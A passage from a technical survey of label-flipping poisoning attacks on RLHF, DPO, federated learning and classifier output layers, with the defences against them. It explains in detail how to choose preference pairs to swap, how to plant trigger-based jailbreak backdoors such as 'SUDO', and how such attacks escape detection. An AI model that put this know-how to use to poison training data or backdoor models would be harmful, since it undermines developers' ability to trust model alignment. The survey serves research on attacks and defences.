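In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use the comparisons to train a reward model, which scores answers. They then train the language model, called the policy at this stage, to write answers that score highly, usually with the proximal policy optimisation (PPO) algorithm.

A reward model is typically a language model with a new output layer. The new layer computes a single number, the reward r = w · h, instead of a logit for every possible next word. Here h is the feature vector for the prompt and answer together, and w is the layer's only row of weights.

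Let D be the feature vector of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected answer. The difference between their rewards is d = w · D. In the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, a judge picks the preferred answer with probability σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where σ is the sigmoid function. Training minimises −ln σ(d), which is the cross-entropy loss of a two-class classifier with margin d.

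- With the true label, the gradient for w is −(1 − σ(d))D.
- A swap reverses the signs of D and d, so the gradient becomes σ(d)D.
- The second gradient minus the first is σ(d)D + (1 − σ(d))D = D.

A swap therefore always adds exactly D to the gradient, whatever the current weights are. (A false class label changes two rows of weights, but a reward model has only one.)

Suppose the two features measure how safe and how long an answer is. The judge prefers a short refusal with h = (2, 1) to a longer, harmful answer with h = (1, 2), so D = (1, −1). If w = (1, 0), the reward depends only on safety, with d = 1 and σ(d) ≈ 0.73. The gradient is (−0.27, 0.27) with the true label and (0.73, −0.73) with the swapped one. At a learning rate of 0.1, a step on the true label changes w to about (1.03, −0.03). A step on the swapped label changes w to about (0.93, 0.07), which slightly reduces the weight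 on safety and makes the reward increase slightly with length.

As with class labels, the effect spreads to similar examples. For another pair with feature difference D′, the swap lowers the reward difference by η(D · D′). An attacker who wants longer answers would therefore look for pairs in which the rejected answer is much longer than the preferred one.

### Training without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the language model on the comparisons directly. It starts from the goal of RLHF's second stage, which is to maximise the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the language model as it was before this stage. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The policy π that best meets this goal is

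π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where x is the prompt, y is an answer, π_ref is the reference model, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β ln(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β ln Z(x)

Both answers in a comparison have the same prompt, so the Z term cancels from the reward difference. DPO uses the remaining difference as d in the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the language model to minimise that loss. The language model's probabilities thus act as an implicit reward.

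Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) show in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* that a swap here adds a vector equal to the gradient of ln π for the preferred answer minus the same gradient for the rejected one, all multiplied by β. In a log-linear policy, where fixed features and one set of weights determine the probabilities, this vector is βD and stays constant during training. In a neural network, it changes as the weights change. It also changes in a reward model whose earlier layers are trained, because h then changes too.

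### The fewest swaps

When the features are fixed, swaps affect the trained reward model only through the sum of their D vectors, so two sets of swaps with the same sum produce the same reward model. For instance, one swap with D = (2, −2) has the same effect as two swaps with D = (1, −1) each.

Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, use this to reduce the number of swaps in an existing attack. They look for the smallest set of swaps with the same sum as the original set. If labels can be partly flipped, this search is a linear programme that standard software can solve, and the method then rounds the result to whole labels. It works best when there are many more comparisons than features, because many different sets of swaps then have the same sum. In tests on artificial data, it reduced the number of swaps once there were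 about five times as many comparisons as features.

They also tried the method on real language models, which they trained with DPO. They started from RankPoison, an attack from *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) that swaps 5% of the labels to make answers longer. The table shows how many of those swaps the method saved, and how much longer the answers were than those of a model trained on the original labels. PKU-SafeRLHF has about 74,000 comparisons and HH-RLHF about 161,000.

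| Dataset and model | Swaps saved | Extra length, all swaps | Extra length, fewer swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 13.4% | 44% | 40% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7b | 10.6% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13b | 8.2% | 25% | 37% |
| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 30.4% | 55% | 27% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7b | 29.8% | 108% | 87% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-13b | 20.0% | 163% | 127% |

The method reduced the number of label flips more on the larger dataset, as the theory predicts. It gave no reduction on a third dataset, which had fewer comparisons than features. The attack with fewer flips was sometimes weaker. On HH-RLHF it had only half the effect on Phi-3.5-mini, and the results for the two Llama models vary too much between runs to show whether the attack weakened. The theory assumes fixed features, but DPO changed the whole model.

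Yang and colleagues study an attacker who wants training to produce a particular policy. The attacker calculates the gradient of the honest loss at that policy, then looks for label swaps whose vectors add up to its exact opposite, so that training converges to the target. Finding the smallest such set is NP-hard. If no feature vector is longer than 1, each swap contributes a vector of length at most 2β, so cancelling a gradient g takes at least ‖g‖/(2β) swaps. With β = 0.1 and a gradient of length 20, that is at least 100 swaps.

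Their faster algorithm is greedy. It picks the comparison whose vector is most closely aligned with what remains to be cancelled, subtracts that vector, and repeats. In one test on real comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, the researchers chose 7 swaps out of 50 comparisons, calculated the policy they would produce, and gave the algorithm only that target policy. It found all 7 swaps in about a tenth of a millisecond. The test guaranteed that a solution existed, so it does not show that an attacker can reach any policy they choose. It also used a log-linear policy and gave the attacker full knowledge of the features.

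### Swaps that lengthen answers

RankPoison is the clearest demonstration on a full RLHF pipeline of an attack that only swaps labels. Wang and colleagues chose longer answers as the goal because companies often charge for language models by the token (a word or word fragment). They also wanted the model to remain safe, so that nobody would notice the attack. The attacker

1. finds the pairs in which the rejected answer is longer than the preferred one,
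2. keeps those to which an honestly trained reward model gives nearly equal rewards, up to a quarter of the dataset,
3. and swaps the pairs with the largest difference in length, up to 5% of the dataset.

The second step makes sense because a swap moves w by −ηD relative to training on the true label, and w · D is the reward difference d. If d is close to zero, the move is almost perpendicular to w, so it can add a preference for length without much reducing the existing preference for safety.

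The researchers trained LLaMA-7B with RLHF on PKU-SafeRLHF, using labels that marked which of two answers was less harmful. The table compares RankPoison with random selection from the pairs that pass its first step, and with a version that skips its second step.

| | No swaps | Random choice | RankPoison | Without step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 63.1 | 73.5 | 85.6 | 116.1 |
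| Answers longer than the clean model's | – | 57.1% | 73.1% | 82.4% |
| Reward model's accuracy on safety | 69.9% | 69.9% | 69.0% | 65.8% |
| Harmful answers | 7.4% | 13.7% | 9.9% | 16.7% |

Carefully chosen pairs added roughly twice as much length as randomly chosen ones and did less harm to safety. When the attacker instead favoured answers with exclamation marks, the share of the model's answers containing them rose from 1.7% to 76.3%.

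Wang and colleagues then planted a backdoor by swapping the preference labels only in pairs whose question contained the word "How". Many prompts already contained "How", so they did not have to add a trigger. The attacked model gave longer answers than the clean model to 70.2% of the questions with the trigger and 54.4% of the others. The backdoor was weak because it also affected questions without the trigger.

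### Swaps combined with an added trigger

Several better-known results come from attacks that also change the prompts. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) added the trigger word "SUDO" to the end of some prompts and swapped the labels for those prompts, so that the more harmful answer counted as better. They wanted the trigger to make the model comply with any harmful request. To carry out this attack, an annotator must be able to write prompts as well as choose between two answers.

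In one study, researchers altered part of a set of about 42,500 comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train harmless models. Without poisoning, a reward model based on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 ranked the safer answer higher in 73.3% of test pairs containing the attack's trigger. Poisoning 0.5% of the data, or 212 comparisons, reduced this to 42.5%, and poisoning 5% reduced it to 28.2%. Accuracy on ordinary test pairs stayed at about 74%.

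Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, ran similar attacks on DPO with the same data. Their attacker first trains a model on the honest labels, then picks the comparisons with the largest difference in implicit reward. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of Llama 2 7B's answers to triggered prompts from 1 to 5. After five epochs, poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons gave an average rating of 3.42 when they were selected this way and 2.26 when they were selected at random. Random selection required poisoning 4% of the comparisons to reach 3.43.

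The 0.5% figure applies only to swaps combined with an added trigger. Without a trigger, the attack needed far more data. On Mistral 7B, swapping a chosen 25% of the labels had about the same effect as swapping a random 50%. Swapping half the labels at random leaves them with no information about which answer is better, so the chosen swaps were about as damaging as removing the preference signal altogether.

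RankPoison picks pairs with small reward differences because Wang and colleagues wanted to preserve the preference for safety. Pathmanathan and colleagues wanted to reverse that preference, so their attack picks pairs with large differences. Swapping a pair with a large d pushes w most directly against its current direction.

Knowing the model mattered more here than for simple classifiers. Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B shared 22% of their top 0.5% of comparisons, but Llama 2 7B shared almost none with either. An attacker who selected comparisons using the wrong model would miss most of the best comparisons to flip.

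Pathmanathan and colleagues also found that a lower β made the attack more effective, because the policy could move further from the reference model. This is consistent with the bound of ‖g‖/(2β), because β also scales the gradients from honest labels, so lowering it usually shrinks g along with the attacker's contribution.

### From rewards to answers

Corrupting the reward model does not guarantee that the final language model misbehaves. Rando and Tramèr reversed many of the reward model's judgments by poisoning 0.5% of the data, but the backdoor appeared in the final model only when they poisoned about 5%, at both 7 and 13 billion parameters. With two epochs of PPO instead of one, 3% was enough, though the backdoor was weaker. An attack limited to prompts about murder also succeeded at 3%, but did not generalize well to other topics.

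One reason is that the policy generates its own answers during PPO. The annotator never sees these answers, so the reward model has to generalise to them from the ones he labelled. If the policy never produces the harmful answer during training, it never receives the high reward for that answer.

The penalty for moving away from the reference model also limits the damage. Suppose the reference model gives a harmful answer with probability 0.1%, and the poisoned reward model scores that answer 2 points higher than every alternative. With a penalty weight of β = 1, the best policy multiplies the answer's odds by e², or about 7.4, which raises its probability to only 0.7%. With β = 0.5, the factor is e⁴ and the probability rises to about 5%. Poisoning that raises the rewards of all answers to a prompt equally has no effect on the policy, which depends only on the differences between rewards.

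Still, an accurate reward model does not guarantee a safe policy. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, random label swaps left the reward model's accuracy on safety unchanged at 69.9%, but the policy's share of harmful answers nearly doubled. The accuracy test used existing pairs of answers, while the policy was trained on rewards for new ones. A developer who checks only the reward model's accuracy could therefore miss the attack.

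DPO has no separate reward model, so the effect can weaken at one less stage. That may help explain why Pathmanathan and colleagues needed so little data, but their attack with a trigger needed about 4% to 5% when they poisoned comparisons at random, much like the attack on PPO. Most of the advantage came from choosing which comparisons to poison. Rando and Tramèr tried something similar by poisoning the pairs with the largest reward differences, but this barely improved their attack on the reward model.

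Even with DPO, a model can learn a false preference without fully acting on it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested this by poisoning 10% of the comparisons in HH-RLHF so that a trigger related to AI would make the model express a negative view of AI. The experiment adapted its training pipeline from *PoisonBench* (2024), a benchmark for poisoned preference data that leaves the earlier fine-tuning stage untouched. The attack success rate rose on new prompts, but the learned preference carried over only partly to the model's answers. This is probably because DPO compares two given answers, so training can make the attacker's answer more likely than the other while both remain very unlikely compared with everything else the model could write.

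These experiments used models with at most 13 billion parameters, much smaller than today's leading systems, so the percentages are a rough guide at best. As in the experiments on simple classifiers, the attackers could choose which labels to flip from the whole dataset, which a single annotator cannot do.

### When another model is the judge

*PoisonBench* notes that developers get preference labels from proprietary language models as well as from people, and usually cannot fully trace how the data was made. An attacker could therefore be someone who controls a model judge, as well as a dishonest annotator. Whoever controls the judge controls every label it produces, rather than only those for the comparisons one annotator handles, much like someone who controls the teacher in knowledge distillation.

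A model judge could also do damage without an attacker. If it consistently picks the longer of two similar answers, the D vectors of its mistakes point in roughly the same direction, so they add up instead of cancelling. The result would resemble RankPoison, which selects such pairs. Human annotators may share a bias too, but a developer who uses many of them can at least compare their labels. Asking the same model again would not reveal a bias that affects all its answers.

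This argument is based on the gradient, not on experiments. None of the attacks above used a manipulated model judge, so they do not show how large the effect would be or how easily an outsider could cause it.

### Losses that tolerate false preferences

Most proposed defences change the DPO loss to allow for random mistakes. The simplest, cDPO, uses soft labels. If the developer expects a share ε of the labels to be wrong, the target probability for the preferred answer becomes 1 − ε instead of 1.

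Another method, rDPO, tries to remove the effect of the mistakes altogether. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives its loss as

L_robust = ((1 − ε) L(A, B) − ε L(B, A)) / (1 − 2ε)

where L(A, B) is the DPO loss with A as the preferred answer and L(B, A) is the loss with the labels swapped. Applying the same formula to a reward model shows why it works. Random swaps add εD to the gradient of a comparison on average. The corrected loss subtracts ε/(1 − 2ε) times the observed difference vector. That vector is D with probability 1 − ε and −D with probability ε, so its average is (1 − 2ε)D, and the correction removes exactly εD. At ε = 0.5 the formula divides by zero, because the labels no longer contain any information. The guide puts most real error rates between 5% and 20%.

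The correction is exact only on average, and only if the developer knows ε and every label is equally likely to be wrong. An attacker who chooses which labels to swap adds the sum of the D vectors for those comparisons. That sum may point in a very different direction from the average, so subtracting a fixed share of every comparison's vector does not cancel it.

Other methods try to treat comparisons individually. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a separate chance of error for each one. According to *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026), ROPO alternates between noise-tolerant training and filtering out suspect comparisons, while PerpCorrect looks for wrong labels by comparing how predictable the two answers are to a language model. According to *PLC-DPO* (2026), most methods also overlook pairs in which neither answer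 is clearly better. Correcting the label on such a pair makes little sense, since neither order is right.

*CompassDPO* (2026) compared several losses on a safety dataset with 0%, 10%, 20% and 30% of the labels swapped at random. All the methods did worse as the share of swapped labels rose, and ordinary DPO was highly sensitive. cDPO and rDPO declined more slowly but still did worse at the higher rates. Dr.DPO, which trains for robustness to shifts in the data, was the best existing method, and the paper reports that its own method did better still.

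In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (October 2026), Yang, Xu and Lai proposed what they believe is the first version of DPO designed to withstand swaps chosen by an attacker. A swap reverses D but does not change its length, so a developer can calculate how much damage each swap could do without knowing which labels are false. If the attacker can make at most K swaps, their method, Trim-K, removes the K comparisons with the longest D vectors before training. A softer version keeps those comparisons but gives them less weight.

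Trim-K also discards honest labels, which may be among the most informative. For log-linear policies, the researchers prove a limit on how far the training gradient can move from the one on clean data, counting both the remaining swaps and the loss of honest labels. A developer can calculate a version of this limit from the vector lengths alone, but it is never lower than the corresponding limit for ordinary DPO. Trimming therefore helps only if the remaining comparisons contain much the same information as the removed ones. In the researchers' experiments, trimming helped most when the attacker concentrated the swaps on comparisons with long D vectors.

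## Label flipping in federated learning

Federated learning trains one model on data that stays with many separate participants, such as phones or hospitals. A server combines the model updates they send without seeing their examples or labels, so it cannot check the labels directly, as the owner of a central dataset could. It has to look for signs of false labels in the updates.

These signs are clearest in the output layer. Several defences detect them reliably when participants have similar data, but the signs are harder to recognise when honest participants have data from different classes. In most experiments, the attacker controls 10% to 50% of the participants, which is far more than anyone is likely to control in a service with millions of users.

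### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The server sends the current model to some or all of the participants.
2. Each participant trains the model on their own data, usually for a few epochs.
3. Each participant returns an update, which is the change in the model's weights.
4. The server averages the updates, usually giving more weight to participants with more examples, and applies the result to the model.

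An attacking participant relabels their own examples of class s as class t before training, then runs the normal training code. This takes no expertise and almost no extra computation.

If all participants have similar data and take one gradient step per round, averaging their updates gives the same result as one step on the pooled data. If some participants relabel all their source-class examples, the effect is the same as relabelling that share of the class in a central dataset. With 40% attackers, the ideal learner's threshold for predicting the source class rises to 0.83, so a model trained by plain averaging should still recognise clear examples until the attackers approach half. Real participants take many steps between averages, which makes the result less predictable.

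### The trace in the output layer

Honest participants and attackers pull rows s and t of the output layer in opposite directions throughout training. With 40% attackers, the model learns to give source-class examples a probability of about 0.6 for s and 0.4 for t, matching the mix of labels. For an example with feature vector h, honest participants then send a gradient of −0.4h for row s, while attackers send 0.6h. The signs are reversed for row t. The gradients for the other classes shrink as the model learns them, because everyone agrees on their labels.

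Jebreel and colleagues had one participant train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images twice, once with correct labels and once with every cat relabelled as a dog. The gradients from the two runs were 115 degrees apart for the cat and dog rows of the output layer, 18 degrees apart for the other rows, and only 0.41 degrees apart across the whole model.

The last figure probably exaggerates how much a large model obscures the attack. The reported length of the whole gradient is about 351,000. At the experiment's usual learning rate of 0.01, a gradient that long would move each of the 11 million parameters by about 1 on average, far too much for ordinary weights. The calculation may have included the network's running normalisation statistics, which flipped labels would hardly affect.

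In a small digit classifier with about 22,000 parameters, honest and false updates formed separate groups even in plots of the whole update. In ResNet-18, the groups separated only in plots of the output layer or of the two rows of that layer affected by the attack. When participants also had different mixes of classes, only plots of those two rows separated the groups clearly.

### Averages that limit outliers

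The earliest defences replace the average with a calculation that extreme updates affect less. Suppose five participants propose changes of 0.8, 0.9, 1.3, 1.4 and −5 to one weight. The mean is −0.12, so one participant has reversed the direction of the change.

- The median takes the middle value, 0.9.
- The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, which gives 1.0.
- Krum compares whole updates. It adds up each update's squared distances to its nearest neighbours and uses the update with the smallest total. Multi-Krum averages several of the updates with the smallest totals.

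Label flipping is hard to filter out with robust aggregation rules such as Krum and the trimmed mean, because the attacker's update comes from ordinary training and rarely looks extreme. Both rules also require an estimate of the number of attackers.

Fung and colleagues proposed FoolsGold in 2020. It gives less weight to updates that are too similar, on the assumption that attackers with a shared goal will send more similar updates than honest participants do. It examines only the output layer. Honest participants with similar data can also send similar updates, so the method may penalise them instead.

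Also in 2020, Tolpegin and colleagues focused on the output-layer weights for the suspected source class. They used principal component analysis, which summarises many numbers by the few directions in which they vary most, and removed updates that differed from the majority. Jebreel and colleagues point out that the server must either know the source class or try every class in turn, and that the original tests used only small models and similar data.

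### Clustering the two suspect rows

The defence by Jebreel and colleagues, later named LFighter, finds the two affected classes automatically. When participants hold broadly similar data, the server does the following in each round:

1. It calculates the length of each participant's gradient for every row of the output layer and adds up the lengths for each row.
2. It picks the two rows with the largest totals as the likely source and target classes.
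3. It extracts each participant's gradients for those two rows and divides the participants into two clusters.
4. For each participant, it finds the largest angle to anyone else in the same cluster. It averages these angles over the cluster and multiplies the result by the cluster's share of the participants.
5. It drops the cluster with the lower score and averages the full updates of everyone else.

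The score is lower for a smaller or tighter cluster. Suppose the largest angles of 8 attackers out of 20 participants average 40 degrees, and those of the 12 honest participants average 70 degrees. The scores are 0.4 × 40 = 16 and 0.6 × 70 = 42, so the server drops the attackers. If the clusters are equal in size, the one with the smaller average angle has the lower score.

The procedure always drops a cluster, even when nobody is attacking. This does little harm if the remaining participants have similar data, but could remove useful information if they don't.

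Jebreel and colleagues tested the defence on MNIST digits with 100 participants, and on CIFAR-10 and IMDB film reviews with 20 participants each. The attackers relabelled 7s as 1s, dogs as cats, or positive reviews as negative. Attackers made up 0% to 50% of the participants.

On evenly divided MNIST data, every method except FoolsGold withstood up to 40% attackers. At 50%, only LFighter and multi-Krum did. FoolsGold penalised the honest participants, whose updates were very similar, and the attack success rate was close to 100%. On evenly divided CIFAR-10 data, however, FoolsGold generally worked well, while the median, trimmed mean and multi-Krum got worse as the number of attackers rose.

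The next table shows how steady source-class accuracy was during training with 40% attackers. Each figure is the standard deviation of that accuracy divided by its mean, so lower is better. Without attackers, plain averaging scored between 0.08 and 0.14. "Zero" means the model classified no source-class test example correctly in any round.

| Data | Plain average | Median | Trimmed mean | Multi-Krum | FoolsGold | LFighter |
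|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, even | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 6.39 | 0.11 |
| MNIST, uneven | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 1.35 | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10, even | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 1.25 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10, uneven | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| IMDB, even | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.27 | Zero | 0.09 | 0.09 |

LFighter was the steadiest method, or tied for steadiest, in every row. With multi-Krum on IMDB, source-class accuracy was zero. Because IMDB has only two classes, this means the model classified every positive review as negative, an attack success rate of 100%.

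In Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer's FL-Defender, the server measures the angles between participants' output-layer gradients, compresses those measurements with principal component analysis, and gives less weight to participants whose results lie far from the centre. FL-Defender uses the same method against backdoors, which are harder to detect because attackers also train on correctly labelled examples of the source class.

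### When honest participants hold different classes

The clustering argument assumes that most honest participants have examples of the source class. If each participant instead has examples of only one digit, someone with only 1s raises the score for 1 and lowers the score for every other digit. An attacker who relabels their 7s as 1s does the same, so the two updates look alike. Honest participants with 7s look unusual because almost everyone else lowers the score for 7.

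Jebreel and colleagues set up federated learning with 100 participants, of whom ten held 7s and ten held 1s. When four of the participants with 7s relabelled them as 1s, the gradients from those four clustered right beside the gradients from the honest participants with 1s.

For this case, LFighter uses a clustering method that chooses the number of clusters itself. If two clusters have their largest gradient in the same row, the server drops the smaller one. This works only if there are fewer attackers than honest participants with examples of the target class. The server also drops any participant who fits no cluster, which catches a lone attacker but would also remove an honest participant with unusual data.

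In the experiment, the method removed no honest participants. The median often kept the attack success rate at 0% but had poor overall or source-class accuracy, so a 0% attack success rate does not prove that the classifier works. Because nine in ten participants lower the score for any given class, the median can easily suppress that class altogether.

The server must choose a version of LFighter. Jebreel and colleagues suggest asking participants which classes they hold, plotting the gradients, or checking the sign of each class's bias gradient. A negative sign indicates that the participant holds that class. The last method does not rely on an attacker's answer, but it shows that an update can reveal something about private labels.

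Real data often fall between these extremes. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, compared 17 defences, though not LFighter, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They scored each defence by adding the share of clean accuracy it preserved to one minus the attack success rate, so a perfect score was 2. Against data poisoning, the best defences scored about 1.8 when participants had similar data and about 1.6 when their data had different mixes of classes.

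Most of the attacks behind those scores were backdoors that altered images as well as labels. Averaged over all defences and settings, label flipping alone succeeded 26.6% of the time on MNIST and 9.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 73.3% and 74.2% for a simple backdoor with a visible trigger. Uneven data did not consistently make label flipping more successful.

### Checking accuracy instead of gradients

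In *AntiFLipper* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2025), each participant measures how often the shared model agrees with their own labels and sends the result to the server, which doesn't examine the updates. If the model has learned mostly from honest data, it will agree less often with flipped labels.

The server gives each of N participants a starting trust of 1/N. In each round, it calculates 0.1 times the squared difference between the participant's accuracy and the average, then adds this to the participant's trust if the accuracy is above average or subtracts it if below. It then rescales the trust values to add up to 1 and uses them as weights. From the third round, it counts how often each participant's trust is below 0.0005, and excludes any participant whose count reaches six.

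In a test of this, 40% of the clients were attackers who swapped the labels of all ten classes in pairs, so that 0s became 1s, 1s became 0s, and so on. The table gives overall accuracy in per cent, averaged over all training rounds. FLAME is a defence that combines clustering, limits on update size and added noise.

| Method | MNIST, even | MNIST, uneven | CIFAR-10, even | CIFAR-10, uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
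| Plain average | 51.85 | 53.99 | 47.21 | 50.95 |
| Median | 96.10 | 95.67 | 63.90 | 60.93 |
| Trimmed mean | 96.18 | 95.61 | 63.77 | 59.66 |
| Multi-Krum | 97.45 | 96.74 | 32.86 | 44.08 |
| FoolsGold | 0.36 | 3.58 | 70.13 | 56.01 |
| FLAME | 97.44 | 97.03 | 67.30 | 37.77 |
| Tolpegin | 97.45 | 96.80 | 70.28 | 53.58 |
| LFighter | 97.45 | 96.76 | 69.96 | 64.58 |
| AntiFLipper | 97.06 | 96.77 | 70.09 | 68.23 |

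FoolsGold's 0.36% accuracy is far worse than guessing. The defence gave most of the weight to the attackers, so the model learned their labels almost perfectly. LFighter did well even though it examines only two rows, probably because attackers who swap every class stand out in any pair of rows.

Rahman and colleagues found that plain averaging did much worse on MNIST than Jebreel and colleagues found with a single pair of classes. Part of the difference may be due to the learning rate, which was ten times higher in Rahman and colleagues' experiments. A higher rate lets each participant fit their own labels more closely before the server averages the results.

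In these tests, AntiFLipper excluded every attacker and no honest participant, finishing between rounds 9 and 18. The server took about 3 milliseconds to combine the MNIST updates, compared with 120 for LFighter. The accuracy check adds about 11% to each participant's computation if they use all their data.

Attackers who swap every class are unusually easy to detect this way. Suppose the model classifies 90% of each class correctly, and 40 of 100 participants relabel just one class in ten. Their measured accuracy falls only to about 81%, 5.4 percentage points below the average. The penalty is about 0.0003 per round, so their trust would take about 33 rounds to fall from 0.01 to the threshold. Rahman and colleagues did not test attacks that relabel only one class.

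The defence also requires software that stops participants from falsifying their accuracy, since an attacker who could report a typical number would escape the penalty. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that an honest participant with persistently unusual data may look the same as an attacker. They describe two other defences that use more information. FLGT (2025) compares last-layer updates to find a trustworthy direction, and FedAlign (2026) combines gradients, accuracy and checks on the data distribution.

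Accuracy cannot measure an attack's effect when the shared model generates images instead of classifying them. *Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs* (Shah and Ghosh, 2026) studies generators that produce an image of a requested class. Flipped labels make the generator produce the source class when a user asks for the target class. The damage to the images' meaning grew in proportion to the strength of the attack, but the deviation from the true distribution grew only with the square of that strength. A weak attack can therefore do noticeable damage while barely affecting quality measures that ignore the labels.

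### How many participants an attacker can control

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that most of this research assumes far too many attackers. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control 25% of them. Someone with that much access could make money more easily by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud. Based on surveys and discussions with specialists, the paper puts the realistic limit at about 0.1% of participants for attacks that change only training data, and 0.01% for those that alter updates directly.

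Large services choose only a few participants per round. If 0.1% of all participants are attackers and the server picks 50 at random, about 95% of rounds will include no attacker.

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested an improved label-flipping attack meant to reduce overall accuracy. In one version, the attacker trains a substitute model and gives each example the label to which that model assigns the lowest probability. When 0.1% of participants were attackers and the server used plain averaging, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 85.4% to 85.3% on a set of shopping records. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, the paper reports a loss of 2 percentage points in one place and about 5 in another.

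Even these losses required each attacker to train on 20,000 to 50,000 false examples, while a typical honest participant had 20 to 50. Limiting how much data each participant can use alone made the attack almost harmless. Norm-bounding, which shrinks any update longer than a set limit, did too. With norm-bounding or another robust rule, the loss was at most 1 percentage point at realistic shares of attackers.

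The experiments do not settle the question for targeted attacks, which can ruin accuracy on one class without much effect on overall accuracy. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor in a federated model despite state-of-the-art defences.

Still, having few attackers should limit many targeted attacks too. If 0.1% of participants relabel a common class and everyone has similar data, the ideal learner's threshold moves only from 0.5 to 0.5005. An attack is more likely to succeed on a class that few participants have examples of. If only one participant in 500 has any, attackers making up 0.1% of all participants could supply as many false labels for that class as honest participants supply true ones.

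Few papers have directly rebutted Shejwalkar and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues object that the study covered only direct changes to updates and small numbers of attackers, leaving the effect of larger groups unclear. The first objection is wrong, since the study tests label flipping at length, and the second doesn't address its argument that larger groups are unrealistic. Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer partly accept that argument, citing Gboard when they limit attackers to 20% in FL-Defender, but this is still 200 times the limit Shejwalkar and colleagues propose.

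The 0.1% estimate depends on Shejwalkar and colleagues' assumption that the provider keeps out fake and hijacked accounts. The webmail study that found 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts suggests how hard that can be. That many accounts would be 0.11% of a service with a billion users, close to the proposed limit, but 5.5% of one with 20 million users.

In a federation of 20 hospitals, one dishonest member makes up 5% of the participants. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider direct tampering unlikely in such federations, because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their systems. They also found that label flipping had no effect when a small share of the patients or customers supplied false data, even if those people were concentrated at a few organisations.

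## Changing the output layer or the loss directly

An attacker who can edit a classifier's weights, or the code that trains it, can get the effects of false labels without changing any labels. For example, swapping two rows of the output layer gives the same predictions as swapping two class names throughout the training set. The attacker can also move a single input into another class by slightly changing two rows in the direction a false label would push them. The training data are clean, so auditing them will find nothing. The developer has to check the model and the training code instead, usually against a trusted copy.

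### Swapping rows

Suppose an attacker swaps the spam and legitimate-mail rows of the weight matrix in a trained mail filter's output layer, along with their biases. This swaps the two logits for every message, so the filter gives each message the opposite label from before.

Swapping the two names on every training example would have produced the same filter with its two output rows swapped. Swapping two logits in a softmax swaps their probabilities, and swapping the label names swaps the matching entries of y. If the starting rows are swapped too, the gradient for the spam row in one run equals the gradient for the legitimate row in the other. The gradient passed back to the earlier layers, Σ_k (p_k − y_k) w_k, then contains the same terms in a different order, so the two runs match at every step apart from the swap. With random starting rows, they differ only as much as any two runs with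 different random starts.

The same argument applies to any reordering of the classes, but only if the attacker relabels every example in the affected classes. If the attacker flips only a fifth of the spam labels, reordering the output layer's rows cannot reproduce the effect.

Swapping the output weights of two classes leaves the sizes and overall distribution of the weights unchanged, so an inspector who looks only at those will miss it. A labelled test set reveals the swap, because accuracy on both classes falls sharply. The attacker can also leave the weights alone and edit the list that matches class names to logits, so a check on the model should cover that list too.

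### The smallest edit for one input

Suppose the classifier puts an input with feature vector h in class s, with margin m over class t. The attacker adds a vector a to row t of the output weight matrix and a vector c to row s. The margin falls to zero when (a − c) · h = m.

- For a given difference d = a − c, the total size of the edit, √(‖a‖² + ‖c‖²), is smallest when the rows share the change equally, with a = d/2 and c = −d/2.
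- The shortest d that satisfies d · h = m points along h, so d = mh/‖h‖².

The smallest edit therefore adds mh/(2‖h‖²) to row t and subtracts the same vector from row s. Its total size is m/(√2‖h‖). This edit ties the two classes' scores, and any slightly larger edit in the same direction changes the prediction to t, provided no third class scores higher.

For the spam message with h = (1, 2) and a margin of 1, the change subtracts (0.1, 0.2) from the spam row and adds it to the legitimate row. The spam row goes from (0, 1) to (−0.1, 0.8), and the legitimate row goes from (1, 0) to (1.1, 0.2). The total size of the change is about 0.316, and both logits are now 1.5.

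Training on a false label moves the rows in this same direction. At a learning rate of 0.1, the changes just calculated equal the difference between a training step on the false label and one on the true label. After the step on the false label, this message still had a margin of 0.29, whereas the direct edit brings it to the boundary.

*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (Evans and Tanner, 2026) proves a more general formula for the smallest change to any single layer that produces a chosen change in the outputs, as long as the later layers can be inverted near the current values. For the last layer and one input, it reduces to the formula above.

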